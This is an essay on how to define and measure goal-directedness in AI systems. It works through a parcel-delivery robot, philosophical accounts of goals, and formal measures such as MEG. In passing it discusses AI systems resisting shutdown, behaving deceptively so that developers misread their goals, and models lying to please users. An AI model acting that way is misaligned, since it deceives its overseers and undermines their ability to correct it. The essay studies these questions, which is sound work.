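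Lowell Nissen complained that accounts like Braithwaite's are "trial and success" theories, which overlook the large amount of behaviour directed at goals that nobody ever attains. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. Israel Scheffler pointed out that dropping the requirement of success makes it hard to say what the goal is. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with trying to catch either a mouse or a bird. If patterns of behaviour are what make something a goal, and the behaviour fits both goals, then there seems to be no fact about which one the cat has, rather than just a fact that an observer can't discover.

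Saying that the cat intends to catch a mouse does not help, because intention is the kind of notion that these philosophers were trying to explain. For a machine, appealing to the designer's intentions explains one purpose by another, and it can also give the wrong answer. Rosenblueth and Wiener noted in 1950 that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended.

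The parcel robot raises a similar problem even when it succeeds. In building A, it reached both the north-east corner and the parcel every time, from various starting points and despite obstacles, so it was plastic and persistent with respect to both outcomes.

### From what a system does to what it would do

An obvious response is to define goals by what a system would do. Sommerhoff's definitions already had this form. On this proposal, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse by persistent means if one appeared. The robot's goal would depend on what it would do if the parcel were somewhere else, even if the parcel never is. The proposal makes transfer part of having a goal more explicitly than the original analysis did.

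Philosophers have tried to define dispositions such as fragility in the same way, and Tugby argues that both projects run into the same counterexamples.

Sometimes the conditions that would test for a goal also remove it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire the moment a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if anyone tested it. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon whenever a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget the mouse it had been waiting for. Tugby also considers a dog that paws at a cave door because it wants to get out. If the door opened, the dog might feel the freezing air and decide to stay.

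David Lewis proposed repairing the account of dispositions by asking what would happen if the thing kept the inner properties that underlie the disposition for long enough. This handles the salmon case, because the salmon changes the cat. But other conditions block a goal without changing the system. Boron rods can stop a pile of uranium from producing a chain reaction, although the uranium is still disposed to produce one. A hawk might always miss its prey because the prey casts confusing shadows, although the hawk's goal is still to kill.

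Something other than a goal can also make a system behave as if it had one. Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would annoy someone nearby so much that they would tear it apart. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't crouching there for cream. This example is less convincing than the others, since the cat presumably does have a standing interest in cream. It shows that this interest does not explain the crouching, and the proposed definition does not specify which interest does.

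One could reply that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. Andrew Woodfield considered a condition of this kind, but Tugby argues that there is no good way to specify it. A list of obstacles, such as salmon, cold air and misleading shadows, would never be complete. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that would prevent the outcome, the condition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is equally true of a cat that has no interest in mice. Restricting the test to "ideal conditions" does not help either, because one has to know the cat's goal to decide which conditions are ideal.

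Tugby considers a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman one of the more promising recent attempts. On their view, something has a disposition if it would display it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this would let us express the breadth of transfer as a number. If the robot would deliver the parcel in 70 of 100 office buildings, one could ask whether 70 is enough and why those 100 buildings are the relevant ones. The proposal allows occasional exceptions, such as the plate of salmon, but it depends on what "suitable" means, and critics have raised a new worry about triviality here too.

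Tugby does not claim to prove that no such definition could work, but the counterexamples do seem to show that passing any one test is not the same as having a goal. They don't count against treating transfer as evidence, because evidence can be useful even if it is sometimes misleading.

### What happened to the robot in building B

In building B, the robot goes to the north-east corner and returns with nothing. Each kind of counterexample suggests a different explanation.

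Perhaps the robot still has the goal in building B, but something there interferes with it. The light might be too dim for its camera to pick out parcels, so it goes to where parcels used to be. This explanation requires that something in the robot is still directed at parcels, and that removing the interference restores the behaviour without retraining. Improving the lighting would be a fair test. But one has to identify the interference independently of the failure. Otherwise an engineer could say that the obstacle is the parcel's being by the stairs, and no failure in any building would count against the claim that the robot has the goal.

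Perhaps the robot lost its goal because of the move. Suppose its software restores the factory settings whenever it connects to an unfamiliar network, so that it arrived at the entrance with the goal and lost it in the lobby. On this explanation, the robot itself changed, and comparing its settings before and after the move could show how. The robot would also fetch the parcel in building B if an engineer kept the old settings in place. But a robot that had lost its goal this way would probably wander rather than steer neatly to a corner.

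Or perhaps the robot never had the goal, and building A made it look as if it did. The parcels in the corner would then resemble the irritable listener in Lewis's example, because they made one disposition produce the result expected from another. For this to be right, the robot must have been disposed to go to the north-east corner of the old post room in building A even if someone had moved the parcels to a different corner. This seems the most likely explanation of the robot's behaviour, and the company could have tested it without a second building.

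### Goals as powers

All these explanations assume that there is a fact about the robot's goal that its successes and failures only partly reveal. Tugby thinks there is such a fact and that nobody should try to reduce it to patterns of actual or hypothetical behaviour. Some philosophers hold that dispositions are real properties, or "powers", that explain what a thing would do. On this view, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, and its fragility is more than the fact that it would break. Tugby proposes that having a goal is such a power, found in complex systems whose behaviour is plastic and persistent.

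A power is directed at its result whether or not the result ever occurs, so a goal that a system never reaches is a power it never manifests. The cat would chase the mouse because that is its goal, and salmon or shadows could interfere without changing that goal. On this view, the robot's behaviour in building B is mainly evidence of whatever goal it has. Transfer still matters, though, because Tugby needs plasticity and persistence to distinguish a missile's power to seek a target from a marble's power to roll. He leaves open how much of them a goal requires.

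He also acknowledges that impossible goals pose a difficulty. Someone might try to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, but it is implausible that they have a power to do that.

*Teleology* (Bird 2025), a review of the book, offers a different objection. Its example is a thermostat whose printed numbers have slipped round the dial, so that setting it to 20 heats the room to 18 degrees. A second thermostat of the same design has its numbers in the right place and is set to 18. The two machines have exactly the same powers and behaviour, yet only the first is failing to achieve its goal. If so, their powers can't determine their goals.

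Tugby could reply that both thermostats have the goal of 18 degrees, and that only the person who set the first one has the goal of 20. This is consistent with his view that a machine's goal can differ from what people intended, but it has the surprising implication that the thermostat with the slipped dial is working perfectly.

Bird also doubts that the proposal establishes irreducible goals, because someone who believes only in ordinary, non-purposive properties and laws of nature could explain everything in the actual world that powers explain.

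### Goals fixed by history

Bird thinks that a thermostat's dial represents a goal because of what its designers and users intend. Other accounts also look beyond a system's present powers, but to the process that shaped its behaviour. One is Ruth Millikan's account of function, on which past successes explain why an action occurs now. Another is Fred Dretske's account of action, which requires that this process be learning. A bird that likes the taste of red pellets might learn to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state, because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the state then amounts to a simple belief that pellets are there, and the pecking is an action governed by this belief. A thermostat does not act in this sense, because its makers built in the connection between temperature and heating.

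In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, and it came to answer "panda" because of internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions but does not seem to pursue anything. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input, and the system's answer does not affect which input comes next. A reinforcement learner gets rewards rather than correct answers, and its outputs affect its later inputs, so it has to learn how to reach situations where it can get more reward.

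The method called Q-learning shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount on later reward. Suppose that the parcel robot gets a reward of 1 at the front desk, that γ is 0.9, that all its estimates start at 0, and that it corrects each error in full. After the first delivery, its last action before the reward has a value of 1. On the next run, the action before that earns no reward itself but leads to a state where the best action is worth 1, so its value rises to 0.9. On the run after that, the preceding action rises to 0.81. Eventually turning left at the water cooler has a high value purely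 because of what it leads to.

Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and holds that a system has goals only if its outputs come from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value in this way. On his account, reinforcement learning therefore gives rise to goals, while supervised learning does not. He warns that psychologists use "goal-directed" in a different sense when they contrast it with habit. A model-free robot can have goals in Butlin's sense, although a psychologist might call everything it does habitual.

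Two consequences of Butlin's account matter for transfer. Engineers often switch off a system's learning once it performs well enough, and Butlin says the system remains an agent afterwards because its outputs still result from the right sort of history. On his account, a copy trained by supervised learning to reproduce a reinforcement learner's behaviour has no goals, however well it matches the original. If the parcel robot had such a copy, the two could succeed and fail in the same buildings, but only the original would have a goal.

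A system can therefore fail outside its training conditions and still have its goal. Butlin does not discuss a case like building B, but moving the robot there does not change how it came to behave as it does. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors regard it as failing. Historical accounts similarly imply that the robot can fail in building B only because it still has its goal. These accounts require some behaviour to have succeeded during training, though not anywhere else, so the problem of failure returns for a learner that never earned any reward.

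### A history that fits two goals

The robot's training in building A poses a harder problem, which also arises for some of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. The rewarded runs are consistent with a goal involving corners as well as one involving parcels.

One can try to break the tie by asking what the reward depended on. Suppose a scanner at the desk read the label on each parcel. Going to the corner and coming back empty-handed would have earned nothing, and a parcel from anywhere else would have earned the full reward. Someone giving a historical account can then say that the robot's goal is to deliver parcels and that it is failing in building B. This helps us decide whether the robot is doing what it is supposed to do, but it gives the wrong prediction about where the robot will go. It also still relies on runs that never took place, though now on what the scanner would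 have done in them rather than what the robot would have done.

Suppose instead that a clerk handed out the rewards by pressing a button. She only ever saw the robot return from the corner with a parcel, and we cannot say what she would have done in any other case. Nothing in this history determines whether the robot was rewarded for fetching parcels or for going to the corner. Someone who holds a historical account could conclude that the robot's goal is indeterminate, or that its goal is only to fetch parcels from that corner.

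Alternatively, the robot's goal may simply be reward. This fits Butlin's account best, since he explains a learner's actions by their contribution to greater reward. But that goal is equally compatible with searching by the stairs and going to an empty corner.

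## Goals attributed by interpretation or by internal representation

Someone watching the robot in building B may care more about where it will go next than about what its training rewarded. Daniel Dennett made this kind of prediction the test of whether a system has goals. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working it out from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs.

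Dennett thinks that taking the intentional stance is justified only if it makes prediction more accurate or less laborious. Nobody could predict a woman's lunch order from the positions of her atoms, but someone who knows that she is vegetarian and in a hurry might predict it quite well. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well enough, the system really has beliefs and goals, whatever goes on inside it. He is willing to count thermostats among such systems. Philosophers call the general view interpretationism.

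### How wide a range the prediction must cover

The criterion needs an account of what counts as predicting or explaining behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) suggest that the explanation should be simpler than its rivals and accurate across a sufficiently wide array of counterfactual circumstances. But they leave open how wide is sufficient, just as definitions of persistence leave open what "certain range" of disturbances is required.

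If only building A counts, the robot that wanders in building B passes the test and has the goal. In building A, "it wants to bring the parcel to the desk" predicts where the robot will end up on every run, even when someone has left a trolley in the corridor. A list of motor commands would be much longer and would fail as soon as the trolley moved. If the range also includes 99 other buildings and the robot wanders in all of them, the same attribution is right in only one building out of 100. "It delivers parcels in building A and drifts about elsewhere" predicts its behaviour much better, but sounds more like a description of a machine's limits than of a goal.

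The answer also depends on whether we count days or buildings. If the robot has spent 990 days in building A and ten in building B, the attribution has been right on 99% of days but in only half of the buildings. The idea of good prediction doesn't specify which count to use.

Dennett's intentional stance involves expectations about how a system would respond to change, so he cannot restrict the relevant range of behaviour to what a robot has actually done. Treating the robot as rational means expecting it to take another route if someone closes a corridor. Dennett also compares systems by how sensitively they adjust to such changes. Interpretationism therefore makes some transfer part of having a goal, but doesn't specify how much.

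The robot that marches to the empty corner raises a different problem, because interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, the robot would make the same march whether it wanted to visit corners or wanted parcels and believed that they were always in the north-east corner.

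An interpreter can explain an agent's failure by a false belief and still attribute the goal to it. This flexibility is partly an advantage, because a bad chess player can want to win as much as a good one does, and the interpreter can attribute the difference in their play to their beliefs. But if an interpreter could explain every failure this way, no failure would ever be evidence that an agent lacked a goal.

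One limit is that beliefs should respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein report Grace Helton's argument that a system has a belief only if it ought to revise that belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and therefore only if it can. After one trip to the empty corner, it is reasonable to say that the robot was mistaken about where the parcel was. After 50 trips, some of them past the parcel on its shelf, that explanation is hard to take seriously. Repeated trials in building B are therefore more informative than a single one, even if the robot does the same thing every time.

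### Why alignment writers ask for transfer

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have drawn on the intentional stance partly to avoid making goals trivial. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories of the world, to represent how much an agent prefers them. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can assign 1 to the exact history that occurs and 0 to every other. If maximising a utility function were enough to have a goal, even a rock would have the goal of lying still.

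Shah's suggestion that a goal should predict behaviour in new circumstances helps exclude such cases. A utility function that only copies the robot's past movements doesn't predict what it will do in a new building. Extending the function to cover every possible building would make it about as complicated as a full description of the robot's policy. The description "wants to win" is short and remains useful in chess positions nobody has seen before. Shah says that if he played chess against Magnus Carlsen, he couldn't predict Carlsen's moves but could predict that Carlsen would win.

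Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects that the intentional stance works only if one already knows which goals a system is likely to have. We know this about people but may not know it about a neural network with a trillion parameters. One reply is that useful goals have to be fairly simple, which leaves few candidates. But in the parcel robot example, "fetch the parcel" and "go to the corner" are both simple, so simplicity may not be enough to identify the goal. Ngo also points out that a system might behave deceptively, which would make the behaviour its developers observe a poor guide to its goals.

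Ngo's own criteria are mostly about how a system works. A highly goal-directed system is aware of itself as part of the world, considers possible plans and evaluates them by their outcomes. It is sensitive to large-scale and long-term effects, and its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best. It also adapts its plans when circumstances change. This last criterion, flexibility, requires behaviour to transfer across contexts, but Ngo does not treat it as strictly necessary. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them. He adds that the system must keep the same goal for more than a few minutes, though not forever.

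By 2021, alignment writers had proposed enough accounts of goal-directedness for five tests of a good definition to emerge from them:

- It should not allow every possible utility function to count as a goal.
- It should help to explain and predict behaviour better than a mechanical description does.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their environment.
- They should take more account of long-term consequences.
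- They should pursue their goals more efficiently.

The requirement to adapt, usually called generalisation, seems to be the least controversial of these, at least for systems with some minimum competence. A system can meet it without succeeding everywhere. The robot at the round doorknob can meet it, because it adjusts its route to the parcel's new position and lacks only the skill to open the door.

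However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The tests summarise what people tend to mean by "goal-directed", and many of these people are interested in the concept because of arguments about AI risk. For example, the prediction that a system will resist being turned off depends on a concept of goals that carry over to new situations. That is a good reason to use such a concept, but it does not show that a robot that fetches parcels only in building A has no goal in any other sense. And if no sensible definition makes an argument about AI risk work, it may be right to give up that argument.

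### Goals as states inside the system

The engineer who opened up the robot used a different criterion, which philosophers call representationalism. On this view, a system has a goal if it contains a state that stands for an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome.

This raises the question of what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed:

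- The state carries information about the thing it represents.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- The system reasons with it in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It came about through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

They argue that large language models have states that meet all five. One of their examples is a model that learned to play Othello from lists of moves. Its training data left out games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, but it played those games just as well. This suggests that it had learned more than particular games, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to win.

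Some of these conditions also fit beliefs better than goals. Smoke carries information about fire because there is usually a fire where there is smoke, but a goal usually represents something that hasn't happened yet. Causal theories of representation handle this by reversing the direction of causation. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a desire to eat ice cream represents ice cream because it tends to cause the person to eat some.

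The state that guides the robot in building A leads it to both the parcel and the corner, so the engineer cannot tell that the state represents parcels just by finding it active during successful deliveries. Like an interpreter, she has to consider cases that did not occur in training.

But she can create such cases by changing the robot rather than the building. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. Its framework is meant to apply to systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models. It also links the issue to safety, because systems that robustly encode preferred states and pursue them across contexts can be hard to predict and control.

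To test this in the robot, the engineer could replace its stored description of a parcel with a description of an umbrella, and put an umbrella on the second floor of building A. If the robot fetches the umbrella, the description was helping to determine its destination. If it goes to the north-east corner as usual, the description was probably not its goal. She could also corrupt the description slightly and see whether the robot restores it, which would be evidence that something in the robot stabilises the goal.

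This can provide much of the evidence that a move to building B would. But it still depends on a new situation, because the robot never had to fetch an umbrella from upstairs in training. If the umbrella were in the north-east corner, the test would show very little.

A representationalist must also decide how widely the state has to operate. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, including that it should occur across various domains and typically help to generate the system's output. If similar conditions apply to goals, then having a goal requires transfer on this view too, although only the state and its influence have to transfer, and the system need not succeed. The robot at the doorknob could easily meet these conditions. In building B, the wandering robot might still have an active description of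 the parcel, but if the description no longer affects where it goes, it is at best doubtful that the robot has the goal there.

### Unity of purpose

The intentional stance requires a rational agent's goals to fit together reasonably well, so that it does not spend the morning undoing what it did the night before. Representational accounts tend to leave this requirement out. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts that treat representations as real internal states should also require some coherence among a system's goals.

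Shea notes that biologists rely on the same requirement when they make sense of an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent. One can ask what a hare is "trying" to do because its colouring, hearing and speed all help it escape foxes. If half its traits helped foxes find it, the question would have no good answer. Shea thinks that mechanisms that help an AI system achieve unity of purpose are an important ingredient of agency, and that the system becomes more of an agent as these mechanisms become more sophisticated.

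Suppose a robot fetches parcels in building A and waters plants in building B, with no connection between the two routines. Its goals never conflict, because it is never in both buildings at once. If unity of purpose only requires that goals don't conflict, the robot has it by luck. But the robot lacks unity if that requires some way of handling conflicts, as would become clear if someone put a plant in building A. The robot might then go back and forth between the plant and the post room, or stick with whichever task it started first. Shea's emphasis on mechanisms suggests the more demanding interpretation, though a system that fell short of it would presumably still be an agent, but to a lesser degree.

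A system can also have either unity or transfer without the other. A planner that has one goal and a map of one building is unified but can't use its plans elsewhere. A robot that carries parcels to the desk and then back to the post room, all day and in any building, transfers both of its goals but isn't unified, because each goal undoes the other and nothing is achieved overall. Shea's requirement therefore can't replace a requirement of transfer, although a collection of unconnected local routines is likely to fail both.

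Hurley's defence of context-bound reasons seems compatible with Shea's argument. In her example, a monkey can reason well about rivals but cannot make the same inferences about fruit. This kind of inference is limited to one context, but the monkey's goals could still be unified. If the monkey sees ripe fruit next to a dominant rival, it has to choose between eating and staying away, and it may have a sensible way of choosing even if it could not work out which of two trees has more fruit. Hurley would disagree with Shea only if unity of purpose required all information to be available for every purpose, and Shea's argument does not seem to need that.

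An animal has to reconcile its goals because it has only one body. But a language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and what it pursues in one need not be consistent with what it pursues in another.

### Whether a chatbot's behaviour is stable enough for desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have dispositions to act stable enough for us to attribute desires to them. They dismiss the worry that a system that only produces text can't act, because people do a great deal through text, and a human whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

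Some of their evidence comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder, and that ChatGPT-4 asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory in dealing with other agents. These changes could also be a simpler effect of what was already in the conversation.

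Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large objective into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. This is the kind of persistence that made the falcon's hunting look goal-directed. But Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious about this evidence because users set the agents' goals and each session usually starts without any memory of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current alignment methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do.

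The fact that users set the goals seems the least worrying of these, since an employee can adopt a goal because her manager asks her to. Shallowness is more serious, because it suggests a different prompt might remove the apparent goal.

Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a slight change in the wording of a question can produce a very different response from a language model. That makes it hard to see the responses as different means to a single end. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, and they suggest two possible replies.

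One view is that each session produces a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with a user on Tuesday has the goal of winning the game, but no interest in the poem that the same model wrote on Monday. Chalmers defends a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks users talk to "quasi-agents", which are tied to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to the model or the hardware. Quasi-agents have quasi-desires, meaning that one can interpret their behaviour as showing desires, whether or not these are desires in any deeper sense. The blog post *tools agents and sycophantic things* likewise applies the intentional stance to a single interaction with a model.

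This reply narrows the range until the attribution works. That can be legitimate, because winning a chess game takes many coordinated moves, which leaves plenty to explain within one session. A conversation is also not an entirely arbitrary boundary, since information carries over from one message to the next but usually not to other conversations. But the goal is then of little use for predicting what the same model will do in another conversation. And if a small change of wording within a conversation also changed the goal, the defender would need to divide the session into even smaller agents, and attributing goals to them would hardly help with prediction.

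The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its different responses are ways of achieving it. The model may then say things it doesn't believe, so its changing answers would be a sign of lying rather than of lacking beliefs. This might be true, but "pleasing the user" is vague enough to fit almost any response. A good explanation would let us predict how a particular change of wording will change the answer.

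Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. They would like to see, for instance, how much models' strategies in games vary when researchers change the prompts. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes another useful test. The experimenters infer a model's preferences from its choices between pairs of options and check whether the preferred outcomes also work as incentives in other tasks.

The experimenters first had to find tasks on which a model could do better by trying harder. A heavy-handed instruction did not raise scores on standard benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and coding, apparently because the models already do their best on those. It did improve some kinds of writing, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts, so they used these. If a model consistently chooses an outcome but never works harder for it, the choices might reflect only how it answers questions about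 choices, although the failure to respond to incentives could have other explanations. If the preference also affects its essays, it looks more like a desire.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to make progress, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internal activity. But they note that instability is a problem for representationalists too. A state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not play a steady enough role to be a belief or a desire.

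### The verdicts on the four robots

| What the robot does in building B | Interpretation | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the parcel to the desk | It has the goal of fetching parcels, or a similar goal that no test has yet ruled out. | It has the goal of fetching parcels if a state that stands for the parcel guided it. |
| Goes to the empty corner every time | It probably has the goal of reaching the corner. | Its goal is whatever the guiding state stands for, which is probably the corner. |
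| Heads for the parcel but can't open the door | It has the goal of fetching parcels but lacks a skill. | It has the goal of fetching parcels if a state that stands for the parcel guided it. |
| Wanders | It has the goal of fetching parcels if only building A counts, and probably no goal if many buildings count. | It may have had the goal in building A, and it keeps the goal only if the relevant state still has enough influence. |

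The criteria give largely the same results for the first three robots. They can give different results for the wandering one, because an engineer might find a representation of the parcel that guided the robot in building A, even if its behaviour across 100 buildings is too disorganised for the intentional stance to be useful.

The main problem for interpretationism is that whether a system has a goal can depend on which range of contexts is chosen. If the right range depends on one's purposes, as an interpretationist could say, then a company with one building could correctly say that the wandering robot has the goal of fetching parcels, while a company with 100 buildings could correctly deny it, although nothing about the robot differs. That is awkward if the goal is supposed to explain what the robot does, since the explanation shouldn't depend on who owns the robot. The companies could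 avoid contradicting each other by saying only that the robot has the goal in building A, but then there would be no single answer to whether it has the goal.

Representationalism avoids this problem only if there is a fact about what the internal state represents. If what the state would cause in other situations determines whether it represents parcels or corners, the representationalist also has to say which situations count. If the state's history determines this, the question remains open for the clerk who has only ever seen parcels come from one corner.

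## Formal measures of goal-directedness and what has been proved

Computing a score for goal-directedness or proving a theorem about it requires specifying which situations count towards having a goal, which a verbal definition can easily leave vague. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have proposed formal definitions of agents, goals and intentions. These definitions differ most in where they refer to contexts.

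### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An "agent" explanation specifies a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. Suppose we have a record of observations x and actions y. We work out how probable those actions are on average across all the devices we are considering, M_d(y | x), and across all the agents, M_g(y | x). If we start with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

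P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

They tried this on a triangle moving round a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent explanation had one balloon as its goal and allowed for some errors. In each device explanation, the next move depended on the last move and the kind of square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent explanations as under the device explanations. The agent explanations also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. The device explanations fit better when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall.

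The behaviour of the maze program that follows the right-hand wall transfers widely, but a short rule describes it so well that attributing a goal adds little. On this measure, wide transfer is not enough to make something an agent.

Transfer isn't strictly necessary either, because contexts enter the formula only through the record of what the system did. The formula doesn't depend on what the triangle would have done if someone had moved the balloon. "Get the parcel" and "go to the corner" would work equally well as agent explanations of the parcel robot's behaviour in building A.

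In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Device explanations were strongly favoured if agents had to keep a single goal throughout, but agent explanations were favoured just as strongly if agents could occasionally switch goals. So whether a robot that fetches parcels in one building and waters plants in another counts as an agent could depend on how much goal-switching the observer allows for in advance.

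### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that we cannot tell purpose from luck by looking only at a system's actual behaviour. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

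In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. It slips on ice and goes the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should start stepping left.

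To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable V in a causal model with a "mechanism" variable Ṽ, which fixes how V depends on its causes. Let D be the mouse's decision, X its position and U whether it gets the cheese. The mouse's decision rule D̃ responds to the cheese's mechanism if

P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(Ũ = u′))

for some settings u and u′, with everything else held fixed. Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. Getting the cheese is an end, because D̃ responds to Ũ even when U has no further effects, and stops responding if the mouse's decision no longer affects anything. Position is only a means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

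They prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. The proof relies on five assumptions, two of which are especially demanding. Agents must choose optimally under every combination of interventions on mechanisms, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. On this account, transfer is part of being an agent, and the theorem assumes a great deal of transfer.

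However, the system must have a chance to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it will not adapt. They count the policy together with its training process as an agent, because retraining in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

Building B can therefore give two results for the same robot. If the company moves the finished robot there, it goes to the empty corner and fails the test. If the company retrains it there with the same rewards for parcels, it learns to go to the shelf by the stairs, and the system of robot plus training passes. The second result is evidence of what the training is directed at, but it doesn't help predict how the finished robot will behave when it is first moved to building C.

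A robot that plans with a map may be an exception, since it could adapt to a corrected map without any retraining.

### A score that depends on the mixture of contexts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that one can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the earlier procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), doesn't need these variables and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

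One starts with a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that some policy could attain, one finds the policy that attains it while being as random as possible in other respects. This avoids assuming more about the system than the utility level requires. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

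The number β is a rationality parameter. At zero the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is the advantage that the best-fitting π_β has over a uniform guess in predicting what the system does. With n possible actions, this is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)].

The score for a sequence of decisions is the sum of the terms, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

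Contexts enter through E_π, which is an average over the situations the system meets. Suppose that the parcel robot comes to a junction where one of two turnings leads to the parcel. It always takes the right turning in building A and chooses at random in building B. Let utility be +1 for the right turning and −1 for the wrong one. In both buildings, a policy with parameter β takes the right turning with the same probability,

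q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

In building A alone, the best fit is q = 1, and the score is ln 2 = 0.693. In building B alone, the best fit is q = 0.5, and the score is 0. If the robot spends half its time in each, it takes the right turning in 75% of cases, so the best fit is q = 0.75, and the score is

0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2 = 0.131.

If the first robot spends 80% of its time in building A, it is correct in 90% of cases, and the same calculation gives 0.368. The table also has a second robot, which always takes the correct turning in building A and always takes the wrong one in building B, because the wrong one leads to the north-east corner.

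| Share of decisions in building A | Score if random in building B | Score if always wrong in building B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.131 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.193 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.693 |

Each robot follows the same policy in every row. Only the mixture of contexts changes, and this moves the first robot's score from the maximum to the minimum. The score also depends on whether we treat the buildings as one context or two. If we scored them separately and took the average, the first robot would get 0.347 for equal shares instead of 0.131, because each building could then have its own value of β.

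The bottom right figure gives the second robot the maximum score for directedness towards parcels, even though it always walks away from them in that building. This is because β can be negative, so consistently avoiding an outcome scores as highly as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that would make such scores negative. If we instead score the second robot on visiting corners, it gets 0.693 in every row. With equal shares, the corner goal therefore scores 0.693 and the parcel goal 0, whereas in building A alone they tie.

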